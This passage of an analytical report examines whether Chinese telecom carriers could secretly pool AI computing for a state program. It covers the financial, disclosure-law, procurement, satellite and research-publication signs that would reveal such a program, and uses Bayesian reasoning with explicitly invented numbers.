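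Better evidence supports the claim that private laboratories keep their most useful computing and their talent outside the carriers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total AI computing at 2.7–2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which the carriers own 4–7%, about the same as their share of the industry ministry's total. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports that 52 centers across China have more than 10,000 AI chips each. The carriers have disclosed only about eight sites or clusters of that size.

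MERICS doubted that the carriers could compete in AI services without private partners, and the lists of models on their platforms support that view. Open weights reduce the need for partners to run existing models. A ministry could run DeepSeek's published models on China Telecom's chips without DeepSeek's help, so the carriers already have access to some of the private laboratories' best work. But they do not have the researchers who could train the next version.

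An analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* says that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent dominate today, but that the national network Bloomberg described could give the carriers a central role.

Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) argues that the reported plan may contain little new money, because officials had already projected about RMB2 trillion of investment in January 2025. Spread over five years, the total is RMB400 billion a year, about five times what the three carriers are on course to spend on computing in 2026. If a quarter of that paid for carrier-run data centers, the carriers' annual investment in computing would more than double, and private laboratories short of chips would have much more reason to rent from them.

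## Whether a consolidation could stay quiet, and what would reveal it

The carriers could probably give one of their existing clusters to a secret project without outsiders noticing. A project large enough to rival the leading American laboratories would be much harder to hide, because it would take a large share of China's accelerators and a site that satellites can photograph. Either project would need an order, a budget, chips, a site, a research team and a way to remove other users.

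### What a hidden program would need

The Party's leaders could easily keep an order secret by giving it to the carriers' chairmen in person. From 1962, a small committee under Premier Zhou Enlai directed China's nuclear weapons program without public notice. Secrecy is harder when many companies have to take part. For example, MIIT openly addressed its 2025 notice on the computing campaign to central enterprises because it wanted applicants.

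The RMB45–93 billion needed to match xAI's 100,000 H100s would stand out in China Mobile's capital spending. Its unlisted parent, CMCC, could pay for the cluster from less than two years of dividends. If CMCC made a large withdrawal from its deposits with the listed group, outsiders would see it in the listed company's accounts but would have to guess where the money went.

Chips are the hardest item to obtain quietly, because the same cluster would take between a fifth and a half of the 910Cs that Huawei might make in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's chip shortage to get worse.

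Other customers would therefore have to wait. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's output, according to TechNode (2026). A long delay to that order might mean that the state had been supplied first, but production problems at Huawei could also cause one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips go, but customs records can't show which Chinese company received a Chinese chip. The government could gradually buy chips through ordinary tenders, a few thousand at a time, but the oldest would be out of date before it had enough.

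A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 180–210 MW for the computing equipment, based on Epoch AI's estimates for two campuses in Inner Mongolia, one owned by Huawei and one by Vnet, which work out at 1.8 to 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. That is about twice the power of one of China Telecom's 100 MW campuses, but two neighbouring campuses could share the load. In Hohhot, Data Center Map places China Telecom's campus 1.2 km from China Mobile's, a distance that light in a fiber covers in about six microseconds. New cooling equipment would be noticeable, though new fiber in existing ducts would be practically invisible.

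Published papers name many of the people who train China Telecom's models. If dozens of them stopped publishing in the same year, other researchers would notice. To get stronger researchers, a program would have to recruit from DeepSeek or ByteDance, whose staff the Chinese technology press follows closely.

Removing other users might attract little attention from investors. Suppose China Mobile had taken 20 EFLOPS away from paying customers for the first half of 2026. At its average revenue per unit of capacity, it would have lost about RMB1 billion, or 0.2% of the revenue from its principal businesses. Its intelligent computing revenue would have grown by 85% instead of 130%, which investors would probably still have considered a good result. Complaints would come from the customers, especially any with leases to enforce.

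### What the listed companies must disclose

The *Administrative Measures for Information Disclosure by Listed Companies*, issued by the securities regulator CSRC, require mainland-listed companies to publish regular reports, with audited accounts once a year, and to promptly announce events that could move the share price. Hong Kong has a similar duty. The disclosure rules of CRRC, which is listed in both markets, give Hong Kong's definition of inside information as information that most traders in the shares do not know and that would probably affect the price materially if they did. An earlier version of the mainland measures also required companies to publish at home, at the same time, whatever they disclosed abroad. In practice, a carrier has to meet the stricter of the two standards.

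Neither exchange requires a carrier to report its EFLOPS, the size of its clusters or the name of every customer. The carriers publish capacity figures voluntarily and can change what those figures cover. China Telecom's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) gave a headline figure of 77 EFLOPS that combined its own machines with its partners'. The company now reports its own share separately, but it could go back to a single total without breaking a rule.

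Dealings with the parent, CMCC, are more tightly regulated. Hong Kong's stock exchange measures them against the listed company's assets, revenue and market value. A deal below 0.1% on every measure is generally exempt, a larger one needs an announcement, and one of 5% or more normally needs a vote of the independent shareholders. On China Mobile's 2025 revenue, those thresholds are about RMB1.05 billion and RMB52.5 billion. At the company's average revenue of RMB3.80 per chip-hour, the lower amount would pay for about 31,500 chips for a year. The real number is probably smaller, because that average includes chips that earn nothing and the exchange can add similar deals together. Still, CMCC might be able to rent a ten-thousand-card cluster from China Mobile without an announcement.

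Secrecy law creates a wider gap. A CSRC rule that took effect on 1 July 2025 exempts companies from disclosing state secrets and similarly protected information (China Law & Practice, *Provisions for the Administration of the Deferment and Exemption*, 2025). To use the exemption, a company needs "solid and sufficient evidence" that the information qualifies, according to Mok's summary in *Legislation roundup* (2025). The Chinese text of the rule applies the exemption to regular reports as well as to announcements of single events. It also forbids companies to leak a secret in interviews or in answers to investors, so a shareholder who asked about a cluster missing from the reports would get no hint.

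Companies may not use the rule to mislead investors, and the range of matters they withhold should in principle stay as it was when they first listed. China Mobile listed in Shanghai in January 2022, so a secret AI project would presumably add to that range and need strong evidence. That evidence would satisfy officials but would not inform the public. In its explanation of the rule, the CSRC acknowledged that a few companies were suspected of abusing exemptions.

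A company can withhold the details of a project, but the cost still appears in its accounts. Under older rules on corporate restructurings, the responsible authority first had to certify that a company's information was secret. Law.asia's *Determination of confidential info in material asset restructurings of listcos* describes how Baotou Beifang Chuangye then published its documents with the confidential parts removed. Investors could see that there was a deal and that some information was missing. A carrier that bought RMB50 billion of chips for a secret project would similarly have to record the purchase in its capital spending, perhaps under a vague label.

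Hong Kong's rules would not necessarily force disclosure of a consolidation. The city's securities regulator can waive disclosure that would break another jurisdiction's law, and since 2024 Hong Kong has had its own offence of disclosing state secrets, including scientific ones. Checking the accounts would also be difficult. Bloomberg Law's *New Chinese Regulations Reiterating Rules on State Secrets* describes a ban on removing auditors' working papers from the mainland without approval if they contain state secrets. Rules from 2023 also govern how companies listed abroad handle confidential files.

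### Unlisted parents and defense groups

If CMCC owned the cluster itself, it would still need a building. Its agreement with the listed company on machine rooms and ducts had about RMB4.3 billion unused under the 2025 cap. Depending on how the agreement divides the cap, CMCC might be able to rent a data hall without exceeding it. The listed company's annual report would then show a somewhat higher total for leasing. Bonds could make the arrangement harder to keep quiet, because an unlisted parent that sells them to the public has to publish accounts for the buyers.

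Defense and electronics groups could hide a consolidation more easily. China Electronics Technology Group, an unlisted central enterprise that makes radar and other military electronics, has guarded sites and staff with security clearances. Some of its subsidiaries are listed, but they routinely withhold information. The disclosure rules of its cybersecurity company, 中电科网络安全科技股份有限公司 (*信息披露管理制度（第 6 版）*), have a separate chapter on deferrals and exemptions. A new secret project would hardly stand out in such a group. If the main site were there, the carriers might provide only fiber and some extra computing, and a search of their accounts would miss the site.

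### Tenders, permits, papers and job moves

Procurement records are the easiest evidence to trace. Yicai Global counted 2,454 AI servers in China Mobile's purchases for 2023–24 and 4,175 in China Telecom's. China Telecom's servers were worth about RMB8.4 billion and, at eight accelerators per server, contained about 33,000 chips. Such tenders show what headquarters bought, but seldom which site the machines went to or who uses them.

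Even the military publishes some of its purchases. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined several hundred notices from the armed forces' procurement network over six months of 2025. He found growing use of Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times (2025). Reuters found procurement notices and patents that supported part of this but could not verify all of them. Secret purchases presumably go through other channels, so the public notices are a biased sample.

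Permit filings can reveal even which chips a developer plans to install. Bloomberg used investment approvals and other local documents to find 39 planned data centers, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, whose developers intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the developers named the processors in their filings, although American export controls barred them from buying any. About 70% of the capacity was to go into one government-backed complex near Yiwu in Xinjiang, according to The Decoder, which also names Infinigence AI as a customer for about 2,000 of the chips. The developers told local officials about plans they had good reason to hide from Washington, though it is much less certain that they ever got the chips.

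Research papers have exposed a state computing center before. Around 2021 China built a new Sunway supercomputer, among the fastest in the world, without entering it in the international TOP500 ranking. Outsiders learned about it largely from its users' papers, one of which won a major computing prize in November 2021. China Telecom's papers are the best source on its 8,192-chip training runs. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, from Georgetown University's CSET, applied the method to a whole field and found that work on general AI was concentrated around Beijing. The method depends on scientists who want to publish, and a secret program could forbid them to.

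Hiring can reveal a project early, as DeepSeek's did for its data center in Inner Mongolia. Senior appointments can too. China Telecom's chief technology officer, Li Xuelong, who leads its AI institute, came from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does a lot of defense research. His appointment was public and his scientific reputation easily explains it, but it would be much harder to explain why ten of DeepSeek's lead engineers had joined him at China Telecom.

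### Power connections and satellite images

Huawei's campus in Hohhot is the best example of what satellite images can show. Epoch AI's satellite explorer marks the campus's substation, on-site power, backup generators and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment is especially useful for estimating the amount of computing, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat.

Epoch AI also worked out when each building started up. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks in the picture. These streaks showed that Building 1 was running in June 2025, twenty months after workers began clearing the land. Images from March 2026 showed water vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. By May, Building 4 had spinning fans and cars parked outside. For Building 2, the analysts relied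 on a local government notice about a completion filing in September and added three months for installing servers.

The images do not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI calls ByteDance's role "speculative" at Vnet's campus in Ulanqab, which has 221 MW of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) names Alibaba as the owner of the chips at a 169 MW campus but only as their likely user. A huge site without a confirmed customer can therefore be an ordinary commercial project.

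Coverage of China is also poor. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts its coverage at 44% of the world's AI computing, across 86 sites. Only three of those sites are Chinese, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. The three are Huawei, Vnet and Alibaba campuses with a total of about 236,000 H100-equivalents, less than 9% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country, and none belongs to a carrier. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the analysts mostly find sites through announcements, news reports and other people's databases, and then look for them in the images, so they could easily miss a site that nobody had mentioned.

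Announcements can also overstate how much has been built. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* warns that developers have not yet built all the projects they have announced. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements.

A government could put the chips inside a steelworks, which already has a large power connection and plenty of cooling equipment. An analyst with no reason to look there would probably not find them. It could also use an underground site. Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, points to a command complex of about 1,500 acres southwest of the capital, where a lake could provide cooling and partly hide the heat. Hiding 200 MW of heat would be difficult, because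 in one day it would warm a lake of 10 million cubic metres by about 0.4°C if no heat escaped, and thermal satellites can measure surface temperature.

Analysts can also identify a site and still misjudge the program behind it. In August 1964, American analysts correctly identified China's nuclear test site from satellite photographs, but they thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year because they underestimated China's supply of fissile material. China tested its first bomb that October.

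### Three explanations for the same buildout

The argument for a state program starts with the Party's ambitions. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is a top priority for China's leaders. His best argument is that the many official documents about factories and hospitals do not show indifference to AGI, because Beijing sees wide use and frontier research as supporting each other. He cites a 2023 plan by the city of Beijing to pool computing from several clouds, and Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to win the advantage in AI.

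If Johnson is right, SASAC's emphasis on industrial use is weaker evidence against a program than it first appears, though it is not evidence for one either. He expects firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance, rather than the carriers, to turn breakthroughs into products. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another route to AGI that does not depend on the carriers, in which state-backed organisations spread AI through a city so that the AI can learn from daily life.

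*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and SCSP, describes China's data center construction as a state-directed campaign linked to the military. Strider's page promoting the report counts 856 organisations in the buildout, of which 88, about a tenth, have documented military or defense ties. Such a tie can be much weaker than a military order for computing.

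The commercial explanation, which the carriers themselves give, is that telephone companies need something new to sell and government policy favors wide use of AI. China Telecom's service revenue grew only 1.2% in the first half of 2025, while its revenue from AI and intelligent computing services grew 89.4% to RMB6.3 billion. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that China cared more about using existing AI than about racing to AGI. The commercial explanation accounts for the carriers' token plans, their small sites in every province and their large dividends, which a secret program would not need.

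A third possible purpose is to build a market for Chinese chips. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes how customers become comfortable with local suppliers and developers become tied to local software, until the Chinese market could be closed to Nvidia even if Washington lifted its controls. Data center policy speeds this up by setting standards that domestic companies can meet. The carriers are well suited to building this market because they buy in bulk and can specify Huawei's software in a tender. China Mobile has also released OISA, a design for connecting accelerators to one another, which chip makers can license and build into their chips. A company that only wanted to rent out computing would have less reason to release such a design.

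All three purposes could be present at once. A carrier might buy Ascend chips to please its owner and rent them out to earn money, and the government could later take them for a project nobody had planned at the time of purchase.

### Signs that would separate them

The table gives rough judgments of how often each sign would appear if that purpose were the main one. They are not measurements.

| Sign | State program | Telecom business | Market for Chinese chips |
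|---|---|---|---|
| EFLOPS totals grow | almost always | almost always | almost always |
| Tenders specify Chinese chips | usually | often | almost always |
| Headquarters centralises scheduling | usually | usually | sometimes |
| Buying continues while many chips sit idle | rarely | rarely | often |
| Very large single-site cluster with no named customer | usually | sometimes | sometimes |
| Research team stops publishing | often | sometimes | rarely |
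| Outside sales fall at full occupancy | often | rarely | rarely |
| Leading private researchers move to a carrier | often | rarely | rarely |

Growing totals, which get the most press attention, are almost useless for detecting a consolidation. A fall in outside sales while the machines stay fully used would be much more informative, because someone would be using the chips without paying. Even then, the carrier might be training a larger model of its own.

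China Mobile's figures currently show the opposite pattern. Its capacity grew 84% in the year to June 2026, while its half-year revenue from intelligent computing grew 130%. Customers seem to be paying for a larger share of that capacity, or paying more per chip.

### An illustrative update with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a sign should change an estimate:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign with a program ÷ chance of the sign without one)

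To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that a hidden program exists, which is odds of 1 to 19. A sign that is twice as likely if the program exists as if it doesn't raises the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. A sign that is ten times as likely raises them to 10 to 19, or about 34%. A sign that is equally likely either way, such as growing EFLOPS totals, leaves the estimate at 5% however often it appears.

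An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signs only if the signs are independent of each other both when a program exists and when it doesn't. Two such signs, each ten times as likely if a program exists, would raise the estimate to 84%. But if the signs were a large cluster with no named customer and a fall in outside sales, they would not be independent, because a carrier that began training a big commercial model would produce both. Once the analyst has counted the cluster, the fall in sales might be only 1.5 times as likely if a program exists, and the estimate would be 44%.

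News coverage causes the same mistake more often. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* and TechNode both rely on Bloomberg's reporting from unnamed sources, so an analyst who treated them as two confirmations would be counting that reporting twice.

### Whether silence is evidence

Webster admits that there is no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the Beijing complex, then adds that a government committed to a covert program would hide any evidence. This is true, so the lack of evidence does not rule out a program. But it does not make one more likely either, because a carrier without a secret cluster would also leave no evidence of one, whether it was trying to replace telephone revenue or to support Huawei.

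If a program would stay hidden 90% of the time, and there were a 1% chance of a false alarm when no program existed, continued silence would lower the same invented 5% estimate slightly, to 4.6%. If outsiders could detect half of all such programs, silence would lower it to 2.6%. The smaller reduction is probably closer to the truth because coverage of Chinese sites is so thin.

The estimate can rise when a regular flow of information stops. If China Telecom stopped reporting its own EFLOPS and its engineers stopped publishing in the same half-year, that would deserve attention, though the cause could still be ordinary. For example, China's supercomputing centers largely stopped entering new machines in the TOP500 after the United States put several of the centers under export restrictions, probably to avoid more restrictions.
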